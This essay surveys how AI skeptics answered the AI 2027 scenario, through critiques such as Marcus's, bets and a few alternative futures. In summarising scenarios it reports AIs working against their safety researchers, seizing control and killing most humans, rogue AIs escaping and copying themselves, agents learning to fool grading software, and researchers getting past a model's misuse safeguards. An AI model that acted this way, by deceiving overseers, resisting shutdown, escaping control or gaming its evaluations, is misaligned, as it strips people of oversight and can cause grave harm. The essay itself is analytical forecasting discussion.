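# Why AI progress skeptics write critiques rather than detailed future scenarios

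## What are AI scenarios, critiques and bets?

An AI scenario describes one possible future of artificial intelligence as a sequence of events, usually with dates. The best-known scenarios come from people with short timelines, who think that AI able to do most human cognitive work will probably arrive within a few years. Skeptics expect AI's capabilities, profits or social effects to fall well short of what the leading developers predict, or to come much later. They also publish plenty, but mostly in the form of critiques and bets. In a critique, the author argues against someone else's account of the future without giving a full alternative. In a bet, two sides put money on a condition that anyone can check on a set date.

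Scenarios, critiques and bets differ in how many things an author can get wrong. A scenario writer has to predict a series of events and can be wrong about each one. If the scenario needs eight things to happen, a critic only has to show that one of them won't, and doesn't have to say what will happen instead. A bettor names a threshold and a deadline, and doesn't have to predict what happens before then.

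### AI 2027

The most widely discussed AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work. Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, and Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, worked on it with him full-time. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

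The chapters cover several months each through 2025 and 2026, and from January 2027 the story goes month by month. A panel beside the text updates as the reader scrolls. For 2026 it shows $35 billion of annual revenue for OpenBrain, the fictional leading AI company, and 2.5 percent of US power capacity going to AI. The authors used a fictional company to avoid singling out a real one.

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50 percent faster than they would without AI help. Early in 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model (the numbers produced by training, which are in effect the model itself). An intelligence explosion follows, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI systems do AI research. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that outdoes the best human coders, and by December it has superintelligence,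 an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Meanwhile, its safety researchers find signs that the newest system is working against them. Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of people from the company and the government has to decide whether to slow down.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps going, the AIs gradually take control of everything, and in 2030 they kill almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain takes a few months to switch to a safer design, and the gamble succeeds. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team thought the race ending was more likely, but wrote two endings to show what success might look like and to avoid seeming more certain than they were. They also tried to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving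 the safety problem in two or three months, but couldn't come up with one they found realistic.

People can write scenarios for purposes other than forecasting. A military planner, for example, can write one about an improbable war to test whether the plans hold up. The *AI 2027* team had a harder goal, which their foreword gives as "predictive accuracy". It is not obvious what accuracy means for a story with hundreds of invented details. Lifland told Filan that the team tried to write what they thought most likely on the big questions (how fast AI improves, whether its goals go wrong, how far the government gets involved), but chose specific details that they knew were improbable. He recalled giving the particular goals that the AIs end up with perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance.

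They also did not always choose the most likely next event, for a reason Lifland explains with arithmetic. Suppose that each month there is a 3 percent chance of something really strange. An author who always picks the most likely next event will write only uneventful months. But over three years the chance of at least one strange event is about two in three, so a story with no surprises is less likely than one with at least one. Lifland thinks the team probably still included too few strange events.

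The title caused a different misunderstanding. In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note to its foreword explaining that 2027 had been its authors' modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do all human cognitive work), and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the most likely year, while the median is the date by which a forecaster sees a 50 percent chance that AGI has arrived. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and spreads the other 80 percent evenly over the next thirty years has a mode of 2027 and a median in 2039.

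The gap was smaller for the actual authors. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their median dates for AGI at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. By January 2026, when Kokotajlo judged that events were running somewhat slower than the story, these had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. A later revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, brought the group's estimates slightly closer again. At the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario" and admitted that the team kept the year 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. Still, readers had some reason to take the title for a confident prediction, and the group has conceded that it did not report its medians very prominently.

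### The story that stopped in 2026

*AI 2027* is a sequel to *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the following five years that Kokotajlo posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote 2022 first, then wrote 2023 taking 2022 as given, and so on. He complained that most stories about the future start from an ending and arrange events to reach it. Working forwards would at least force him to ask what would really happen next, and he reported that this made it painfully obvious how little he knew.

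He had meant to continue the story until it reached utopia, extinction or some other end state. It stops in 2026 because he "chickened out", as he told Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. In his draft chapter for 2027, AI was beginning to automate its own development. The uncertainty became overwhelming, so he deleted that chapter and published the rest.

*AI 2027* more or less supplies that missing chapter. Alexander told Patel that the heads of AI companies predict AGI in three years and superintelligence in five, which sounds crazy to people who look at today's chatbots, because nobody has shown them anything in between. The scenario provides what he called, borrowing from evolution, the "transitional fossils", a month-by-month account of the steps from the AI of 2025 to superintelligence. He said that providing these steps was the easy part and being right was the hard part, and that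 such forecasts usually end in total humiliation.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that detailed scenarios are risky. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that most forecasters give the probability of an event happening by some date because a full story is far less likely to be true. He sees stories as a complement to such forecasts. Writing a story can reveal that a future that sounded absurd consists of steps that each make sense, or that one that sounded reasonable has plot holes its author can't fix.

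### Denying a step, naming a threshold

*The “AI 2027” Scenario*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is almost purely a critique. Marcus accepts the scenario's first chapter, in which AI agents are unreliable, but doubts the next, in which OpenBrain has an AI that is great at helping with research by the end of 2025. If this step comes late, he points out, everything after it will too. He also complains that the story doesn't explain how anyone built each new system. Finally, he calculates that if eight necessary conditions each have a 1 in 20 chance and are independent, the whole story has a probability of about 4 in 100 billion.

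Marcus's complaint about mechanism is stronger than his number. He picked the 5 percent for illustration, and the conditions are not independent, since an AI that can do all of a company's coding is more likely to be able to do its research. Even an uneventful story would get a probability near zero if it were split into enough conditions. Marcus concludes that general intelligence is further off than *AI 2027* depicts, by years if not decades. He says little about the world in the meantime, beyond a guess that AI agents will remain buggy demonstrations for years. His critique did not need a rival scenario to be complete, though *AI 2027* had invited critics to write them and offered prizes for the best.

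Bets are more exact and even shorter. In August 2026 five people agreed the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a bet on whether US real GDP per head will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on yes. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 on no. At those odds the yes side breaks even if the chance is 20 percent, so, leaving aside interest and non-financial motives, the first three should think the chance is higher than that and the other two should think it is lower. But Moll and Ho would win if AI research stalled in 2027, if AI companies went bankrupt, or if AI proved hugely beneficial and GDP per head grew by 14 percent.

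Some texts fall between these forms. In *AI Bubble 2027*, whose title borrows from *AI 2027*, Zitron (2025) went beyond critique and began to describe an alternative future in which the AI boom might end. He listed the events that he thought would bring it down and discussed the next 18 months, but declined to use the narrative format or a strict timeline.

### Who the skeptics are

The term "skeptic" covers people who disagree with each other. Marcus is a critic of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data. He thinks such systems have persistent faults, such as making things up, that more of the same training won't fix. But he also says he can't promise that AGI won't arrive within ten years.

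Ed Zitron, the guest on the Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, writes mainly about AI companies' finances. His central claim is that these companies spend far more than they can ever earn, and that investors will eventually notice. He also has a low opinion of the technology.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are slow-diffusion scholars who call AI a "normal" technology, meaning something like electricity. They say the word isn't meant to understate AI's impact (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They reject both utopian and dystopian pictures of AI as a separate species. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

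Other skeptics doubt that AI will upend the economy. They argue from statistics and tend to offer bets. The writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a bet that the US economy will stay basically normal through February 2029. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes his reasoning that terms like AGI are so vague that people can always change the criteria, whereas unemployment and GDP are measurable. The conditions, which zeshen copied to the forum LessWrong, include that unemployment must be no higher than 18 percent and that real GDP must be between 30 percent below and 35 percent above its February 2026 level.

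The economist Bryan Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity and the internet did, a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. He has bet on this view against the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, and *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms. Karnofsky collects $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, gross world product is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan collects $1,000. Karnofsky therefore wins if output either booms or collapses, and neither man had to predict which would happen.

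### Three ways for AI to disappoint

The skeptics also have different futures in mind. In a disappointing-progress future, AI falls clearly short of the expectations that investors paid for, which can happen in at least three ways. In a capability plateau, AI systems go a long time without improving much at the tasks that matter. In an investment bust, AI funding and company values collapse. In slow diffusion, the technology works but takes decades to spread through the economy, because organisations, law and habit hold it back. People often confuse these, and one could set off another, but each can happen alone.

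Kokotajlo himself described a small plateau without a bust. In the 2024 chapter of *What 2026 looks like*, companies stop training substantially bigger models and the hype begins to fade, but demand for chips holds up and some of the applications that failed the year before start to work. The plateau is mild, temporary and mostly in model size, but it shows that companies can survive and people can keep finding uses for existing models when the models stop growing.

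A bust without a plateau in AI progress is just as easy to imagine. Zitron lists what has to happen for the AI boom to end, including slower growth at the chipmaker Nvidia, venture capital running out, the collapse of OpenAI or its rival Anthropic, and a big technology company cutting its spending on data centres. These all concern money or construction. A company can run out of cash in the same month that it releases its best model. The internet kept growing after the dot-com crash of 2000.

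The best evidence that slow diffusion and a plateau in AI progress are separate questions comes from a survey. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' disagreement about AI's economic effects came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how quickly AI would progress. Experts who expect similar AI capabilities can therefore still disagree widely about the economic effects.

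People who expect gradual AI progress can still disagree about whether the AI market will crash. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet between Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), who both expect AI to develop more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Remmelt, who bet on a crash, gives himself roughly a one in four chance of winning. Marcus puts that chance at about 4 percent because he thinks AI products have found paying customers who will stay while the products slowly improve.

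## How did skeptics respond when asked for rival scenarios?

Kokotajlo's team wanted people who disagreed with *AI 2027* to write alternative scenarios as well as criticism. On the front page, the AI Futures Project encouraged readers to "debate and counter this scenario" and said it planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. The project's *About Us* page lists payments of $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind about an important forecast so much that they would have written a substantially different story, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The team also invited bets.

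The page lists three earlier works that would have been good enough: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of the Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. In all three, AI becomes powerful enough to upset the existing order, so none gave skeptics a model for a future in which AI disappoints, though the rules didn't exclude one. A good critique would have given the team part of what it wanted without telling a story, since Alexander hoped in Astral Codex Ten that the scenario would either make short timelines feel plausible or "at least get people talking specifics about why they disagree".

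### The first few weeks

A few weeks after the launch, the AI Futures Project published a selection of the responses. Almost a million people had visited the website, and many skeptics had offered bets. The team had confirmed two of the bets and was still working through the rest. The selection included a long list of criticisms and one alternative scenario, by a writer called Yitzi.

One scenario from a million visitors is less damning than it sounds, because most visitors to a website neither disagree with it nor write anything. A better comparison is with the other responses the team thought worth discussing. Apart from the bets and some memes, the post discusses eleven videos, podcasts, essays and comments, and only Yitzi's is written as a story. The team might have left out other scenarios, but they greeted this one with "Okay, now we're talking", so they would probably have mentioned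 a second.

In Yitzi's story, the intelligence explosion slips into the next decade because a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest slow the growth of computing power, rather than because AI itself disappoints. The team replied that this could well happen, because a story with no surprises is improbable. They supposed that a crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30 percent chance. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 66 percent, and the chance of all three, as in Yitzi's story, is about 3 percent. The team therefore accepted that some such shock was more likely than not, but had written a story without one.

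The team learned less from the bets than they had hoped. Most of the offers were essentially about whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, and the team complained that they could only bet on that so many times before it got boring. They asked instead for bets on what would happen if the explosion did come. Those bets would have revealed more of what the skeptics believed about AI, but still nothing about a future without an explosion.

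Many of the critics on the list were not skeptics. The host of the podcast *Doom Debates* thought the team hadn't gone far enough. Wei Dai, a longtime commenter on AI risk, in effect complained that the scenario's rogue AI is too weak when he asked why it lets its makers shut off its shared memory without a fight. Max Harms wrote *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. He expected things to take only slightly longer than in the story and called the race ending the story's only realistic path. He too wrote a section-by-section critique, although he admitted that his notes "somewhat devolve into exploring alternate scenarios".

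People who expected slower progress mostly objected to single steps in the scenario. Steve Newman pointed out that it compresses about a hundred years of ordinary research into roughly one. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that a process can't speed up much if some part of it stays slow. For example, if AI does 90 percent of a research project instantly and the other 10 percent takes as long as before, the project goes only ten times faster. Newman thought at least one such slow part would turn up. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered, with the team's approval, that an AI better than the best human researchers could do everything those researchers do, so a bottleneck would have to come from somewhere else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. This argument doesn't require a rival scenario, because it concerns only how much AI would speed up research.

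Azeem Azhar's objection was even narrower. He estimated that US tariffs could raise the cost of a top AI data centre by 15 to 17 percent. The AI Futures Project didn't dispute the figure, but noted that the computing power behind the largest AI systems was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 16 percent loss of computing power would take only a month or two to make up.

Anton Leicht came closest to describing a different future. He argued that AI progress slows as AI becomes important, because nimble startups turn into corporate service providers, serving customers uses up computing power that could have gone into research, and the public turns hostile. He gave causes but no dates or events. The team agreed that all three effects were real, but thought the intelligence explosion would take only about a year and would happen mostly out of public view, with private demonstrations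 to keep investors paying.

### Marcus's essay

Gary Marcus read a little of the scenario in draft, and the AI Futures Project thanks him on its website in a list of almost 80 reviewers that also includes Newman. His May 2025 essay is a good example of the skeptical critique because it is long, goes through the story roughly in order, and raises several different objections.

Marcus mostly approves of the aim, which he takes to be scaring people into doing something about AI risk. He first objects that the team offers no measure of impact or study of productivity to support its front-page prediction that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. He adds that AI has so far mattered less than mobile phones or the internet. The objection about missing evidence is fair, but the comparison with phones and the internet is weaker because the prediction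 was about AI much better than anything that existed in 2025.

Marcus then lists broken promises. He recalls assurances in 2023 that hallucinations (an AI's confident inventions) would be gone within months, and in 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017. He adds Duplex, a system for making phone calls on a user's behalf, which Google showed off in 2018 but which had still not fully materialised. He calls it "inexcusable" for forecasters to ignore this record. Alexander cited a different record when he spoke to Patel. In surveys, AI researchers had expected milestones to take ten years when they had already been reached, and on the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for AGI had moved from around 2050 to around 2030 in about five years. Both men can be right about their examples, because Marcus picked products that arrived late, while Alexander picked forecasts that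 turned out too cautious or that the forecasters themselves had abandoned. To judge whether AI people are usually too optimistic, a reader would have to decide which of these a scenario is more like, and neither man does.

The best part of the essay is about how the AIs improve. In the story, each new AI is far better than the last, and one of them improves by training on data generated by other AIs. Marcus doesn't expect this to work everywhere. A computer can produce endless maths problems and check the answers, and the same goes for much of programming. But nobody can check an AI's answer about how a drone war between India and Pakistan would go, or what a 30 percent tariff would do to the world economy. He adds that developers of driverless cars had used synthetic data for nearly a decade without solving their problem. He also points out that when the reader might want to know how the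 third AI was built, the story moves to the White House, where the president is getting a briefing on it.

Marcus's argument about data contains the beginning of a rival scenario. If he is right, AI should advance quickly in fields where a machine can check the answers and lag in the others. He could have described what that would do to software companies, law firms and the military over five years, but he moves on to the next flaw instead.

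Marcus also complains that the team wrote only "a" scenario and gave no probabilities for any others. He guesses that they started from a nightmare and set out to make it vivid. The AI Futures Project says it wrote one period after another with no particular ending in mind, then scrapped the result and started again. *AI 2027* has two endings, as Marcus admits in a footnote, but his complaint still holds because both branch off after AI has automated AI research, and neither shows progress disappointing. The team did consider slower progress. In an appendix that Marcus calls thoughtful, a chart shows forecasters giving some probability to superhuman coding arriving much later, even after 2050, but the team didn't write a scenario for those slower futures.

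At the end, Marcus argues that such scenarios backfire because they help AI companies raise money by making AGI seem imminent, and they encourage hawks in Washington and Beijing to race. He would prefer an international research effort on AI safety, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, an idea he first proposed in 2017. This policy proposal is the only alternative he develops, and he doesn't describe what will happen if nobody adopts it.

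Alexander thinks skeptics in general can't avoid the question of what will happen instead. When Patel suggested starting from the assumption that an intelligence explosion is extremely unlikely, Alexander replied that there is no neutral position in which nothing ever happens. He argued that AI has been improving steadily for a long time, so anyone who expects it to stop is making a definite claim and should say why. Marcus partly does this when he says that agents will inherit the errors of the language models inside them, and that most fields have no good synthetic data. These are reasons to doubt parts of *AI 2027*, but he doesn't say how much progress will slow, when it will slow, or what companies will do after spending so much money on the opposite assumption. Someone who read his essay in 2025 would have had very little idea of what he expected to see in 2028.

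### Two scholars decline

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people from *AI 2027* often asked them what the world would look like in 2027. They would reply, "pretty much like the world in 2025". The *AI 2027* people would then ask about 2035, or 2045, or whatever year they thought the world would have changed by, and saw it as a weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor had no concrete scenarios.

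They refused because they think this kind of forecasting makes sense only to people who already share the other side's view of AI. In their own view, AI's effects on society depend on choices that people and institutions haven't made yet, so many very different futures are possible. They also cite Kokotajlo's 2021 story, which they think was eerily accurate about the technology but got even the direction of its social effects wrong. They say Kokotajlo conceded the second point in a podcast discussion with one of them. They also object to being called "AI skeptics", and are skeptics only in the sense that they expect AI to diffuse slowly.

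Although they refused to write a rival scenario, they do have a view of the future. Their original essay describes a world with much more advanced AI than today's. It gives no dates for that world, and they see no point in looking further ahead until it arrives.

The *AI 2027* team responded to that essay with a critique. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. On the thesis that AI spreads slowly, for example, the team objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis, when the boldest users will set the pace. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The team already had a scenario of their own and said their strongest answer was their whole body of work, but they still went through Narayanan and Kapoor's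 account of the future point by point, much as Marcus had gone through theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor then declined to reply point by point and suggested more moderated conversations instead, having already held eight to ten in the previous year.

### Later scenarios and the missing winner

More alternatives did appear. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* departs from the original in mid-2026 and follows AIs that escape and copy themselves. Its author also hoped to start a debate, but couldn't afford to offer prizes. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), published on the AI Futures Project's own blog, gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only one month behind. The team also offered to train people to write more scenarios. Its project listing at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, proposed supervising scenarios that branch off *AI 2027* by changing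 important variables. A plateau in AI progress could be one such change, but the two stories above keep the rapid progress and change who controls the AI or how many companies have it.

It is unclear whether anyone won the $2,500. The AI Futures Project did not announce a winner in the title of any of its 17 blog posts from 2025, but it may have paid someone privately or mentioned a winner in passing.

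The prize may have been too small. In 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI, with first prizes of $50,000, twenty times as much. Open Philanthropy asked for arguments and received 135 submissions. One first prize went to an essay arguing that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. So people who doubt short timelines will write when a funder asks them to, and they can win. Nobody has offered $50,000 for a story in which AI disappoints, so 135 essays and one early scenario don't show that skeptics refuse to write stories.

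### How would anyone count?

There doesn't seem to be a systematic count of AI scenarios and critiques, sorted by what their authors believe. The closest thing is *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They range from a new AI winter (a long slump in progress and funding) to an intelligence explosion. While writing them, the Centre reviewed earlier work and talked informally with people from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. But the Centre's aim was to help officials test their policies against different futures, and it didn't measure who writes scenarios and who writes critiques.

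Without a count, it is easy to exaggerate the imbalance between critiques and scenarios. Any famous text attracts more replies than there are texts like it, and those replies attract more replies. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a long critique of the scenario, a reader objects that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety, so he is hardly repeating the company's views. Gyges answers that someone can quit over one serious disagreement and still share most of a former employer's assumptions. This exchange adds three replies to one scenario, but counting them all would show only that people argue online.

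It is also a mistake to compare skeptics with the *AI 2027* team instead of with believers in general, because hardly any believers write scenarios. At the launch, Alexander named two predecessors, both of whom wrote stories on the team's list of three good examples. His complaint that nobody had shown the steps from chatbots to superintelligence was about his own side. The AI Futures Project also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people for the scenario, so it isn't surprising that skeptics produced nothing comparable within a few weeks.

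Nobody has run a fair test, which would take equal numbers of believers and skeptics, matched for prominence and for how much they write about AI, and compare what share of each group had published a dated scenario. The replies to *AI 2027* give only a hint of the result. Three rival scenarios came out of the invitation or built on the original: Yitzi's, the one about escaping AIs, and the one about competing companies. AI progresses quickly in the last two, and in Yitzi's it takes a crash, a war scare and mass protest to delay it. None is about the technology itself proving disappointing. Three is a tiny sample, and people who branch off someone else's story will tend to keep its premises, but the replies do suggest that believers rarely write scenarios and skeptics write them even more rarely.

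### Older critics

AI's critics were writing critiques rather than detailed scenarios long before *AI 2027*. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction came true in 1997, about thirty years late. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted both predictions in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and argued that early successes had given way to stagnation. He sorted intelligent tasks by how far formal rules could capture them and expected computers to get stuck on the least rule-bound ones, but he didn't describe how the following decades would unfold.

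The mathematician James Lighthill went slightly further in his 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. Scientists had written to him about the possibility of all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and of machines more intelligent than people by 2000. Lighthill contrasted these hopes with what he saw as 25 years of disappointment. He expected industrial automation and the study of the brain to continue as separate fields, while the work on general-purpose robots that was supposed to connect them faded away. He therefore did describe a disappointing future, but only briefly, and his forecast was more about research departments than the world outside them.

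Simon and Newell hadn't written a scenario either. They published four predictions with the same ten-year deadline, but didn't describe what would happen before then.

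## Which disappointing futures have been written, and by whom?

The fullest story about disappointing AI progress comes from a think tank that takes no view on whether AI will disappoint. Skeptics themselves have written lists of predictions, conditions for a crash, a parody and one serious piece of fiction. Two replies to *AI 2027* tell stories in which progress slows, but in both AI still becomes good enough for most office work. The best-known account of slow diffusion, by Narayanan and Kapoor, has no dates.

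### A plateau, year by year

The Centre for Future Generations published five scenarios in 2025, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI takes over AI research and in whether one developer or many lead the field. In "Plateau", progress is slow and there are many developers.

The Centre starts from four assumptions. AI companies use up the good text on the internet, so extra computing power brings less and less improvement. AI agents train on tasks graded by software, and they learn to fool the software instead of doing the tasks. Businesses need years to fit AI into complicated work. Finally, geopolitical tension and a weak economy put investors off. The scenario therefore contains all three kinds of disappointment, and the plateau helps cause the bust.

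From mid-2025 to early 2026, new models are excellent at maths and programming but will tell users that bowling balls float. Accountants rely on specialised agents every day, but general-purpose agents get lost on irrelevant websites. Researchers worry about running out of data, and funding for the largest data centres becomes harder to find. Europe sees a chance to catch up, and by the end of 2025 one European company has almost matched the American and Chinese leaders.

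In 2026 companies still train much bigger models, because they funded the data centres before the downturn. They get AI agents to write the marking software too. This works well for narrow tasks, but every new field needs its own software, and software written by AI is even easier to fool. Progress slows further by the end of the year. Developers concentrate on shrinking models until they run on phones and laptops, and small groups adapt them to their own languages and communities. Officials in Washington and Beijing lose interest in an AI arms race, since they no longer think AI will give either side a decisive military advantage.

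At the start of 2027 FrontierAI, the leading company, makes a last attempt at a breakthrough, a training run with five times the computing power used for any public model. In the ending called "A bright winter", the new agent is only slightly more reliable than the old one. The chief executive mentions a possible AI winter in an interview, AI shares plunge, and start-ups close or turn to consulting. But tens of millions of people keep using coding assistants and AI companions, and investors cautiously return during 2028. By 2029 most people see AI as just another tool.

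In the other ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the training run succeeds. A rival company releases a comparable model that anyone can download, and in December 2027 a group of researchers gets past its protections against misuse. Hackers use the model to hold shops, transport networks and local governments to ransom. The US, the EU and China hastily ban the open publication of large models, and by 2029 companies and governments have settled into constant vigilance. So in one of Plateau's endings, the plateau is over by the middle of 2027. "A bright winter" seems to be the only one of the Centre's ten endings in which the technology itself falls short and does not recover.

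The method partly explains why there is so little disappointment in the set. The Centre for Future Generations reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster and whether one developer is a year ahead of the rest. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into stories. The 25 factors included a global recession and shortages of data and chips, but the team left these out of the final nine because it thought they mattered mainly by making automated AI research more or less likely. None of the nine questions covers why progress might stop or what a crash would do. The exercise represented a plateau mostly as a "no" to the question about AI research.

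The Centre also attached numbers to its stories. In Plateau, the computing power behind the largest training run at first grows 2.5-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold in the scenario with an intelligence explosion, and the growth fades sooner. The Centre used a test of machine-learning research on which a strong reference solution scores 1 and the best AI scored 0.75 in 2024. It assumed gains of roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year when progress is gradual and 0.2 to 0.25 when it is fast. At the gradual rate, AI would reach 1 between 2027 and 2029, so even Plateau includes years of further progress. In "A bright winter", progress stalls in 2028.

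The team decided not to assign likelihoods to the scenarios because it wanted policymakers to think through every future instead of ranking them. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the outside advisers, though the Centre notes that advisers don't necessarily endorse the result. The scenarios leave out one disappointing future, business as usual, because the Centre thinks existing AI is already enough to change work and culture. The UK government used a similar method for its own AI scenarios for 2030, one of which is titled "AI Disappoints".

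### Predictions and triggers

Alexander had said that a concrete scenario might provoke readers to call it totally wrong and write their own. Lunt (2025) quoted this remark in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and said that *AI 2027* was badly wrong, but wrote a list of predictions rather than a scenario.

Lunt's list has about twenty predictions for the end of 2027, more than half of them about things that won't happen. AI won't meaningfully improve itself, outperform most programmers, run companies or drive a car so well that the owner never has to. The others describe a recognisable world in which many lonely young people spend time with AI companions, and the market for these has at least doubled. Agents can work on simple tasks for much longer without supervision and beat many video games they haven't played before. Programmers complain about the mess AI has made of their code. Most people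 accept that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are reaching a plateau, and argue about what should replace them. This would be a decent setting for a scenario, but Lunt doesn't say what happens in it or in what order.

Lunt expects a plateau because he believes language models have become much better at shallow thinking but hardly better at deep thinking. Shallow thinking includes recall, arithmetic and step-by-step logic. Deep thinking is what the unconscious mind does when it finds a new and useful connection, as in a clever joke or a scientific breakthrough. He blames the models' structure. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, passes information through 96 layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word), so it can't solve a problem that needs more than 96 steps in a row before the next token unless it has memorised the answer.

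Newer models get around this by writing out their reasoning. Lunt compares them to a person who can think about a hard problem for only ten seconds at a time, then has to write down a single word and forget everything else. That overstates the handicap, because a language model also keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens and uses them to produce the next one. Lunt admits he can't prove his theory and is guessing from his experience of programming with AI.

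But he does believe his predictions, and he published them so people could hold him to them. He thinks superintelligence won't arrive until developers switch to a different design, which he expects to be difficult. He also expects AI to become a major problem eventually, so his skepticism is more about timing than danger.

Zitron expects a bust, and *AI Bubble 2027* is most useful for the links it draws between companies. Nvidia accounted for 19 percent of the value of seven big technology companies, which together made up 35 percent of the US stock market. Nvidia was therefore about 7 percent of the whole market, and its value depended on selling more chips every quarter. OpenAI had a contract to pay the data-centre company CoreWeave $11.9 billion over five years, and CoreWeave had billions of dollars of its own debt. OpenAI was also supposed to be paying Oracle $30 billion a year by 2028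 for a huge data centre in Texas. Zitron thought OpenAI would need revenue of at least $4 billion a month to do this, when it was reportedly making $1 billion a month.

Zitron came closest to giving a date when he cited a venture capitalist, who estimated that investors would run out of money in six quarters if they kept spending at the same rate. Zitron took this to mean about February 2027. He expected the collapse to be a series of events lasting perhaps more than a year, as in the housing crash, when many things went wrong before and after the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008.

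He also called the *AI 2027* team cowards for inventing company names. That's unfair to people who put their own names to a story about the end of the world with specific dates, but he has a point. A reader has to decide which company OpenBrain stands for before checking any prediction about it, whereas anyone can look up whether CoreWeave has gone bankrupt.

Zitron came closer to writing a scenario in 2026 with *What If...We're In An AI Bubble? (Part 1)*, where he complained that plenty of people ask whether AI is a bubble but few want to discuss what would happen if it burst. He asked seven "what if" questions, including what happens if customers can't afford to keep paying for AI and if the data centres aren't really getting built, and answered them with a mixture of reporting and "a little bit of fiction". He notes, for example, that OpenAI accounts for $718 billion of the future business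 on the books of Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. He thinks OpenAI's collapse would ruin Oracle and leave the other two short of expected revenue.

Zitron still gave no timetable, because he thought too many questions were unanswered to set precise dates. Even so, he reported in *What If...We're In An AI Bubble? (Part 2)* that the first part had quickly become one of his most-read articles. But only paying subscribers can read the main part of these pieces, while *AI 2027* is free.

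### Bad AI that everybody uses

The one serious piece of fiction by a skeptic is about AI that spreads too fast. A blogger who generally dismisses AI doom stories wrote it in 2025. At the start, a company called Vastum buys an architecture firm, replaces 99 percent of the architects with a chatbot, and lets a property developer called Thom design a block of flats by talking to the chatbot.

The chatbot can't design buildings. It turns Thom's requests into a list of specifications, and an ordinary program assembles a building from a library of ready-made rooms. When Thom gets frustrated, badly paid workers in India secretly take over from the bot. The finished block has no boiler room, mould on the walls, and steps that keep wheelchair users out. Thom still makes more money than he would have with real architects, because Vastum sells the service at a loss, which investors cover. Only the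 tenants suffer, and a housing shortage leaves them little choice.

The story then goes back to the late 2020s to explain how this came about. AI has kept improving at tasks with plenty of data, such as programming, but only slowly elsewhere. The world economy depends on excitement about AI, and the number of users is levelling off. AI companies need their products to replace workers immediately, so they replace experts with AI that isn't good enough and use their influence to discredit those who object. Schools and universities decline, planes crash, and blackouts spread. Eventually a Vastum employee helps connect an AI warning system to America's nuclear weapons. The system mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

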